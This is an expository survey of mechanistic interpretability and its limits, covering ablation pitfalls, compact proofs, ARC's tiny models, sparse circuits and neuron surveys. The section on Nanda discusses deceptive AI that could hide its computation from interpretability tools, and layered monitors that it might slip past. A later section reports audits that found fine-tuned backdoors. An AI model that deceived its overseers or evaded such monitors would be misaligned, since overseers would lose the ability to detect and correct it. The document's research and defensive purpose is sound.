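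Compensation can mislead researchers who use ablation. Suppose component A adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and component B does nothing while A is working but adds 3 points when A's contribution is missing. Ablating either one alone leaves the score unchanged, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Negative heads, which are attention heads that lower the score of a token that other components raise, cause a similar error. If a negative head normally cancels 2 of A's 3 points, ablating A also removes what the head was reacting to, so the score falls by only 1 point.

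Testing components in pairs would reveal B, but a million components form about 500 billion pairs, and a backup may have its own backup. The heuristics post suggests that such redundancy might be common because training may produce several similar rules at the same time.

### A hypothetical model with a million rules

Descriptions of a model's parts can be accurate on average and still leave a serious gap in understanding the model. Suppose a model consists of a million rules, and researchers have described every rule, with a 99% chance that each description is correct. About 10,000 descriptions would then be wrong, and nobody would know which ones. For even a 50% chance of no mistakes, each description would need about a 99.99993% chance of being correct, assuming that mistakes are independent.

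Suppose that one of the misdescribed rules causes harmful behaviour on one input in ten million. The researchers test their descriptions by using them in place of the model and averaging a faithfulness score between 0 and 1 over many prompts. Even if the descriptions fail completely on the triggering input, the expected average falls by at most 0.0000001. A test with a million random prompts would have about a 10% chance of including the trigger, but a service that handled a billion prompts a day would receive it about 100 times a day.

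In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq conjectures that average scores become less informative as models improve. Destroying 95% of the circuits might change GPT-2's output a great deal but GPT-4's much less, because the remaining 5% of GPT-4's circuits could still get many common predictions roughly right. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that current metrics are weak. It reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest metrics that can be devised, so researchers measure progress with easier ones.

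Harmful behaviours that depend on many rules would be harder to miss than those that depend on one. In the hypothetical model, if a harmful behaviour depends on a single rule, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the rule's description is wrong. If it depends on five rules, the chance that all five descriptions are wrong is 1 in 10 billion, again assuming independent mistakes. Planning over several steps presumably takes many rules, so researchers would almost certainly have described parts of it correctly.

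There are two reasons to be cautious about this reassurance. First, mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because researchers often describe a rule from the prompts that activate it most and could repeatedly overlook rare triggers. Second, a correct description of one part of a planner, such as "compares two scores", may look as harmless as a description of a logic gate.

### Hendrycks and Hiscott on complex systems

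Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that explaining a model part by part is the wrong approach. They were responding in part to Amodei, who had recently called for more investment in that approach. They regard neural networks as complex systems, in which a huge number of weakly connected components interact to produce patterns that a few components would not. Scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule in the air.

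Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a short explanation can't fully capture an advanced model. The model's parameters fill terabytes, while people want an explanation short enough to work with, ideally about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could presumably do the same job. A summary can keep the main patterns, but it loses the edge cases that no simple rule handles correctly. They point out that risks often arise in these cases.

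Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, uses for one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components explained the behaviour less well. Models also often keep their overall behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the organisation of a network matters more than its individual components. They recommend representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped to develop, in which researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress those patterns.

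In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to the argument that neural networks are too complex to understand. Potts points out that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and argues that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. This is a good reason to expect networks to be easier to inspect, but a less convincing reason to expect explanations of them to be short, because people designed the architecture and the training procedure but did not write the rules that the network learned.

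The comparison with biology suggests that an explanation of a model could be useful even if it filled a library rather than a paragraph. No biologist can keep everything known about a cell in mind, but biologists can look up what they need and use it. Such an explanation of a model would likewise answer many specific questions, although researchers would still need to check every part before declaring something absent.

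The point about edge cases is harder to answer, but it also counts against representation engineering. A pattern that tracks honesty across thousands of prompts is itself a summary, and may fail on the rare kind of prompt that matters most. Similarly, if removing a layer leaves a model's overall behaviour intact, researchers still don't know what that layer did on unusual inputs.

Potts concedes that, as of August 2025, interpretability had not come close to making AI safer for people. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing the post-training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis did not help anyone foresee the problem or fix it. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on large-scale adversarial testing for now, but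 he would also invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

### Nanda on finding deceptive AI

In May 2025, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, made the narrower argument that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests can detect deceptive AI with high reliability. By high reliability he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He used to believe, as many people in AI safety do, that only interpretability could detect deception reliably, because a deceptive AI could behave perfectly during tests but would find it much harder to fake its internal computation.

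Some of Nanda's reasons concern the tools, which leave errors and can miss concepts spread across many neurons. Researchers also have no known correct answer against which to check how much they have understood. Other reasons concern the models, which he expects to contain some clean structure along with a long tail of odd heuristics, special cases and half-learned behaviours. A capable AI might also learn to arrange its computation so that researchers can't read it with these tools.

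Nanda sees proving a negative as the central difficulty. If researchers find no mechanism for deception, they may have missed one, and nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to be confident that none exists. He is more hopeful that interpretability could demonstrate misalignment where it exists.

The best reply is that researchers may not need to understand most of the model. Deception that works across many situations probably needs an organised mechanism, and current tools find organised mechanisms most easily. Nanda guesses that important capabilities, including deception, are in the clean part of the model, though he says he can't be sure. If he is right, the messy part matters less when the danger is deception. But researchers have not yet explained the parts of the model his guess is about, so they can't use it to certify that a model is safe.

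Others object to any prediction of a young field's limits. In a comment on Charbel-Raphaël's critique, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. A sceptic in the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* allowed that methods far from useful can become useful as they slowly improve. Nanda accepts some of this and is not very confident in his forecast, partly because he thinks AI systems could well do the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability research before superintelligence arrives, and he can't predict what they would find.

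He still wants researchers to use interpretability as one safeguard among several. A check of a model's internal activity that uses little compute could run all the time and, when it detects something suspicious, trigger a check that uses more, such as having a second model read the chain of thought. Developers could also run the two checks separately and act on a warning from either. If each check misses 10% of deceptive actions, only 1% get past both when their failures are independent, but 10% do when both miss the same actions.

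## Small models and proofs: what complete understanding costs

Researchers have no agreed test for whether an explanation of a large model is complete. Some groups have defined a test for very small models, which lets them measure how much work complete understanding takes.

### Proving that a model finds the largest of four numbers

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures understanding by the length of a proof. It studies 151 transformers, each with one attention layer, a single head and no MLP. The models were trained from different random starting weights to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

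There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The simplest way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on all of them, which requires a lot of computation but no understanding of how the model works. This is infeasible for a language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible inputs of just four tokens.

The researchers then worked out the mechanism. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives the number that is one smaller, and raises the output score of whatever it attends to. If the input is 5, 20, 63, 62, about 77% of the attention goes to 63 and almost all the rest to 62, so the model outputs 63. The order of the numbers in the input hardly matters.

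Knowing part of this mechanism shortens the proof. Gross and colleagues showed that a model of this design gets an input right whenever it gets certain simpler inputs right, each with at most three different numbers. For 5, 20, 63, 62, the simpler inputs include 5, 5, 63, 62 and 20, 20, 63, 62. The proof then has to cover roughly 64³ cases instead of 64⁴. Even shorter proofs use the whole mechanism. Because attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, it is possible to group all sufficiently small numbers together and check only the worst case.

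| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Use part of the mechanism | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use the whole mechanism | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The guarantee gets weaker because the described mechanism only approximates what the model does, and the proof must count every doubtful case as an error. When the researchers described some components more accurately, as an average plus a small deviation, the guarantee of the shortest type of proof rose from 34.9% to 70.2% at about the same length. Proofs of the same length also gave stronger guarantees for models that followed the described mechanism more closely.

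The same kind of proof could in principle cover any behaviour researchers can define formally, including a harmful one. But a guarantee of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs unaccounted for, which is far too many to rule out a behaviour that appears on one input in ten million.

### Small errors without structure

The description of the attention head is nearly exact. The head's scores for every pair of numbers form a 64-by-64 table, and the main pattern, that larger numbers get more attention, is about 620 times as strong as the next. But the model computes this table by multiplying several matrices, each with its own small deviations. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, they couldn't explain why the deviations don't build up, so they had to assume the worst possible combination. This made the estimated error orders of magnitude larger than the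 real one, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

Ten thousand errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 100, but in the worst case to 10,000. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small from layer to layer. If so, a model can have a simple main mechanism and still have no short proof. This is a serious problem for models built from heuristics, because a proof about Llama's arithmetic would have to put an upper bound on the combined effect of many thousands of neurons outside the circuit.

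Later work extended the method to somewhat harder tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers have proved useful guarantees for models trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) and on more general group operations, and that more detailed explanations again gave stronger guarantees. The main bottleneck is that people have written each proof by hand. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes another approach, in which verification software finds a circuit and proves that it agrees with the model over a whole region of inputs. Both approaches still work only on small models.

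### A model with 432 parameters that nobody can fully explain

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, published *AlgZoo*, a set of test cases for understanding models completely. It contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, in four families, each trained on a different simple task. ARC has spent the most time on the recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

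A recurrent network reads the list one number at a time and updates the same small group of neurons at each step:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = ReLU(*W* *h*ₜ + *w* *x*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the next number, *h*ₜ holds the neurons' current values, *W* and *w* are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, another matrix turns the neurons' values into a score for each position.

ARC requires an explanation to yield an estimate of the model's accuracy from the weights, without running the model on examples. For the same amount of computation, this estimate should be at least as close to the true accuracy as one from testing the model on random inputs. ARC also uses surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much coincidence the explanation leaves. Checking that a weight is positive adds one bit, because it could as easily have been negative, and a coincidence with a 1 in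 2,048 chance adds 11 bits. An explanation is complete when the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training needed to find the model.

The smallest model ARC works through has 10 parameters and two neurons, handles lists of two numbers, and makes about one error in 13,000. The possible inputs divide into a few regions according to which neurons are active, and a simple formula gives the output in each region. In most regions, the signs and sizes of the weights guarantee the right answer. In two others, the answer is reliable only because two coefficients are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, and this mismatch accounts for the error rate. The explanation takes about 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the amount of selection that training had to do.

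The next model has 32 parameters, handles lists of three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, which let it roughly match sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands the model.

The third model has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, and processes lists of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Checking every region is no longer possible because each neuron can be on or off at each of the ten steps, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, although many of them may never occur. ARC therefore looked for meaningful features. One neuron approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how far the latest number exceeds that earlier maximum. ARC could describe five neurons this way, but most of the other 11 have too many strong connections to separate. The descriptions are also approximate, and the errors grow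 as the neurons become more complex.

ARC used these ideas to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. It needs 22 neurons, though, and most of the trained model's neurons have no known counterpart in it. The researchers found a good way to do the task without learning how the trained model does it.

ARC issued an open challenge to estimate this model's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Readers replied with partial analyses. Keane found that, given which neurons are active at each step, the remaining computation is linear and much easier to study, but added that there was more to the model than this. Meeting ARC's standard also requires working out from the weights how often each pattern of activity occurs.

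### Training a model to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained models that are easier to explain. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which makes it harder for training to spread a concept over many neurons.

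The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that gave the correct token a probability of about 86% on average. Circuits in sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well.

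The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text and compares the average with a threshold. From this, the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. Nikankin and colleagues' description of Llama's arithmetic could not predict errors this way.

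To test faithfulness, Gao and colleagues replaced every node outside the circuit with its average activity over the training data, and the model could still do the task. When they ablated only the circuit's nodes, performance fell sharply.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares these circuits with the GPT-2 circuit found in 2022 for the sentence about Mary and John. That circuit contains over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, more than 1,500 in total, and leaves the MLPs unexplained. The sparse models handle tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The essay acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because GPT-2 already existed and the OpenAI researchers trained their models to be interpretable.

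Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect sparse models will never match the efficiency of dense ones, so the method can't produce an interpretable version of a leading model.

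They therefore tried to link the two kinds of model by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activity and that of an existing dense model at every layer. In one test, the input contained a double quotation mark, and the researchers changed the sparse model's signal to "single". After translation, this change made the dense model much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer models, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

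### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

A small circuit that does a task may not be the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and these looked interpretable. But the same search found a circuit for a nonsense task: continuing "when rita went to the woods," with "when" and the same sentence about a boy with "is". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing between "she" and "he". Learning the nonsense rule would not have helped the model predict its training stories, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

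Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, which a circuit can complete correctly by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second rule. Yet many of the circuits got nearly all of these same-gender sentences wrong.

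Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. The replication also replaced the nodes outside the circuit with zeros, which gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, as Gao and colleagues did. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful but larger circuits, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. One commenter proposed a stricter test in which an adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit to ablate, so that a circuit can't pass just because the effects of the ablations happen to cancel out.

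### Number of rules, interference and spreading

ARC's 16-neuron model is hard to explain even though it has few rules. Most of its neurons affect one another, and the errors in an approximate description grow as the analysis combines them.

Width can make a network easier to analyse. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of an untrained network from its weights alone. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, and its theoretical advantage grows with width. When weights are random, the sum of many small contributions follows a nearly predictable bell curve. Training creates specific relationships between neurons that this approximation misses, and ARC has not yet extended the method to trained networks. The method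 also becomes less efficient as depth increases.

The sparse models suggest that much of a circuit's size comes from ordinary training. A dense model's circuit can be 16 times larger than a sparse model's for the same task, so the task doesn't require all those parts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also found that people can interpret far more of the individual weights in sparse models than in dense ones. But the experiments can't separate spreading from interference, the unwanted effects that concepts have on one another when they share neurons, because setting most weights to zero reduces both.

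Sparse models need more computation, which suggests that sharing neurons is an efficient way to fit many abilities into a network, though some of the extra computation is due to training methods and hardware that suit dense models better. So an arithmetic operation for which Llama uses 3,200 neurons may require far fewer rules. This doesn't make Llama easier to explain unless researchers can recover those simpler rules from its existing weights.

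Parameter decomposition attempts this by splitting a trained model's weights into simple parts that add up to the original, with as few parts as possible active on each input. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the method has been scaled to a transformer with 28 million parameters, not counting those that represent tokens, and that leading models are several orders of magnitude larger.

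Even if researchers could remove interference and spreading, the number of rules would still matter. Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviours in more capable models to have extremely large circuits, even under optimistic assumptions. They also accept that some behaviours may have no simple description.

### Why tiny models may mislead

ARC argues that language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so fully understanding these tiny networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. This is a persuasive reason to test methods on the networks, but a language model may do the same task differently. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that all perfectly tracked whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. Under the same criterion for every network, the smallest sufficient circuit had two neurons in ten of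 them, three in nineteen and four in one. All 151 of Gross and colleagues' models, by contrast, used the same basic mechanism, so whether an explanation carries over to another model probably depends on the task.

Larger models may be easier to understand in some ways. In a network with 16 neurons, there is little room for each neuron to have its own function. Gao and colleagues found that making a sparse model larger, while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, improved both its predictions and its interpretability. ARC's standard is also stricter than many practical questions require. A researcher could learn that a model stores the largest number so far without being able to calculate how often the model makes mistakes.

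The successes may not carry over either. Gross and colleagues' models have one layer, so errors have little chance to build up. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to explain in detail because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Even so, the main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. Scaling up probably also requires finding explanations automatically. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives less than even odds that this is not much harder than training the model.

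Researchers can also use small models with known mechanisms to test the tools they apply to large ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the type of readable substitute that Lindsey and colleagues used to trace Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a toy model built from simple logical operations, the substitute could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step rules that gave the same outputs. So when a trace made with a cross-layer transcoder shows only shallow rules working in parallel, the original model may still contain a longer chain. The single-neuron studies of Llama don't depend on this tool.

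## Surveys of neurons in large models

Studies of very small networks show how much work complete understanding takes, but not whether the parts of a large language model are readable. By 2023 most interpretability researchers thought that a large model's neurons were not readable, because too many seemed polysemantic. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts each strongly activate it and changing its activity affects the model's behaviour in both cases. Researchers therefore turned to learned features, such as those of sparse autoencoders. Several groups went back to neurons in 2026, and some also counted how many neurons a model uses at once.

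### Subject-verb agreement in about 200 neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject. For example, the verb should be "like" after "The athlete that the managers" and "likes" after "The athlete that the manager". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 more to test it. They measured the model's preference, *m*, as the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the other form.

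The model has about 450,000 neurons, so testing them one at a time would take a long time. The researchers instead estimated the effect of each neuron *v* as

effect(*v*) = (*v*(*x*) − *v*(*x*′)) × ∂*m*/∂*v*

Here *v*(*x*) is the neuron's activity on the original sentence, and *v*(*x*′) is its activity on the same sentence with the subject switched from singular to plural or vice versa. The last term is the rate at which *m* changes as the neuron's activity changes. The method treats the network's responses as linear near the given sentence, so a single backward pass gives estimates for all the neurons. The researchers kept the neurons with the largest estimates working and set each of the others to its average activity.

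About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb form. A circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful. It was also almost complete, meaning that ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the model's preference for the correct form. Circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features needed about as many components.

Neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers measured the output of the whole MLP, where the neurons' contributions are added together. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger. Using neurons also avoids the uninterpretable error terms that learned features leave.

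Arora and colleagues used the same method to find a serial chain. For questions about the capital of the state that contains a given city, they identified small sets of neurons for separate steps, such as going from the city to its state. Changing these neurons' activity changed the answer. Lindsey and colleagues had needed a trained substitute for the MLPs to see this kind of chain in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

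The count of 200 is low partly because the question is narrow. A neuron that raises the scores of "like" and "likes" equally has no effect on *m*, so the circuit explains why the model scores one form higher than the other but not why it predicts that verb, or any verb. The count also leaves out attention, which has to carry information about the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb.

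### Cammarata's estimate that 90% have one main job

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, made the much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern language models are readable as they are. He had helped develop the study of individual neurons at OpenAI but had become pessimistic about it.

In many recent models, a neuron's activity is the product of two sums, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. A positive value adds the neuron's fixed list of numbers to the MLP's output, and a negative value subtracts it. Each sign is called a pole. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Counting poles separately raises the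 90% figure, since a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two poles with one job each.

These numbers are very different from those of 2023. Researchers at Anthropic rated neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

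Cammarata acknowledges that the number of poles with one job depends on what counts as one job. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to steam engines and stories about other voyages, so it looks less focused if weak activity counts. An automated tool also reported unrelated jobs for this neuron, but it looked only at the preceding text and so missed that the neuron was often responding to signs that the next word would be "boat". When Cammarata considered only strong activity, about 97% of the cases he examined closely were not arbitrary mixtures, though the samples were small. He treats the 90% figure as a rough indication and included it because early reviewers wanted a number.

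### Whether superposition explains mixed neurons

Cammarata also rejects superposition, the usual explanation for neurons with several functions. Superposition implies that the combinations of functions are close to arbitrary. Much of the early evidence for it came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in that network where a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they thought this stored the feature for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron recovers it.

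He also retrained the network with the same size and training data, but with architectural changes that help deep layers learn. The share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated ones.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new triggers that each resemble an earlier one. A neuron in a language model first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explanation makes the mixture less arbitrary but doesn't shorten the description much, because someone who knew only that the neuron responds to "iy" would not predict its response to "do it yourself".

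In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a position between the two. She expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because compressing both would cause too much interference and the stream needs it much more. In Llama 3 8B, the stream has 4,096 numbers at each position to carry the results of 32 layers with about 14,000 neurons each. If she is right, researchers could label each neuron correctly and still struggle to trace how neurons affect one another, because the signals between them overlap.

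The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) describes another example that Cammarata reinterprets. A neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and cars seems to detect a V shape found in both. The report also includes objections. Chris Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

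### Keeping only the strongest neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, is more precise about what "readable" means. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

To test how many neurons matter at once, the researchers first set the least active 92.2% of neurons in each token's chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the actual next token, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme values, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

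Tigges and colleagues then looked at cases where each neuron is strongly active. They traced which earlier components activate it and which later ones use its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode with far more effect than the others. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. One example in their appendix is a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes.

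AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. The researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A second AI model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The second model also predicted the neuron's activity token by token where the neuron was strongly active. The researchers switched the neuron off and put these predictions in its place, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
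- An AI model used the description to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is the most persuasive, since a description that only fitted known examples probably wouldn't produce a stronger example. The 95% figure is easier to overrate. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 1 passage out of 1,000, and the predictions are wrong for 5% of the passages where it does and 5% of those where it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the predicted activations would include 95 of the 100 passages that strongly activate the neuron, along with about 5,000 that don't.

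All these results also depend on the text the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people wanted interpretability to anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations, and asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. A small rise in average loss is weak evidence about how a model handles such inputs, because rare failures hardly change an average.

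### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron can respond to several things and still have one effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), one of two posts from Anthropic's Fellows Program, examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated except that their answers, John the Ripper and John, share a name, and the neuron raises the score of "John" in both cases. An existing automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention the name.

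In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers, so researchers tracing circuits don't need a new dictionary for each layer.

Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could understand how the model recalled it. Knowledge can therefore be widely distributed and still interpretable.

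The second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests whether readable neurons are useful. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activate them most, and what they add to the output, with no further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders have a similar record against trained methods. Adding a neuron's output steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

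An auditor also used neurons to find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, that researchers had fine-tuned into models. The method compares each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which greatly narrows the search by showing what changed. It requires an earlier version without the behaviour, so it would not help find behaviours learned in the original training.

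The study applied the same comparison to models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The neurons provided evidence of this difference, which a test of the model's answers could miss.

### A smaller share but a larger number

Tigges and colleagues measured the number of neurons in use in only one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen of them were dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole MLP. For each model, the researchers found the smallest share of neurons they could keep on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%.

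The share of neurons a model needs for each token fell with size in all four families of dense models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needs about 20 times as many for each token.

| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
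| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The study also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% excludes the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's one shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting those neurons raises the share they kept to about 18%. When the researchers ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12%.

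The router may also make mixture-of-experts models look cleaner. In two such models, expert neurons were unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the text. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

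The larger counts may overstate the number of parts an explanation must have. The test selects neurons by how strongly they activate, not by how much they affect the prediction, so a better selection method might need fewer. Larger models also start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise allows them a smaller absolute error. The number of neurons needed grows more slowly than the model. In Gemma 3, neurons per token increase twentyfold while parameters increase a hundredfold.

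Even so, the study separates two questions that the word "clean" conflates, whether each neuron is readable and how many neurons are active together. If neurons are readable, researchers can study a model directly, without first training a second network to untangle it. That removes one obstacle to full reverse engineering, but the number of neurons active together is another, and it seems to grow with the size of the model however readable each neuron is. This is also how Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be roughly right, since Cammarata's figure is about naming parts and Hilton's is about understanding what the whole model does with them.

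The size of the second obstacle depends on the question. At 20 words per neuron and 250 words a minute, reading about the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement would take 16 minutes, while reading about the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 needs for one average token would take about 380 hours.

### AI agents as readers

AI systems might be able to do that reading instead of people. In an early attempt, described in the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had GPT-4 write explanations for the neurons of GPT-2. The explanations matched the behaviour of just over 1,000 neurons well but failed for the vast majority. Later systems divide the work into stages. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to separate a neuron's different meanings, then revises each explanation by checking it against the neuron's activity. In three open models, its explanations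 predicted activity better than those written in a single attempt.

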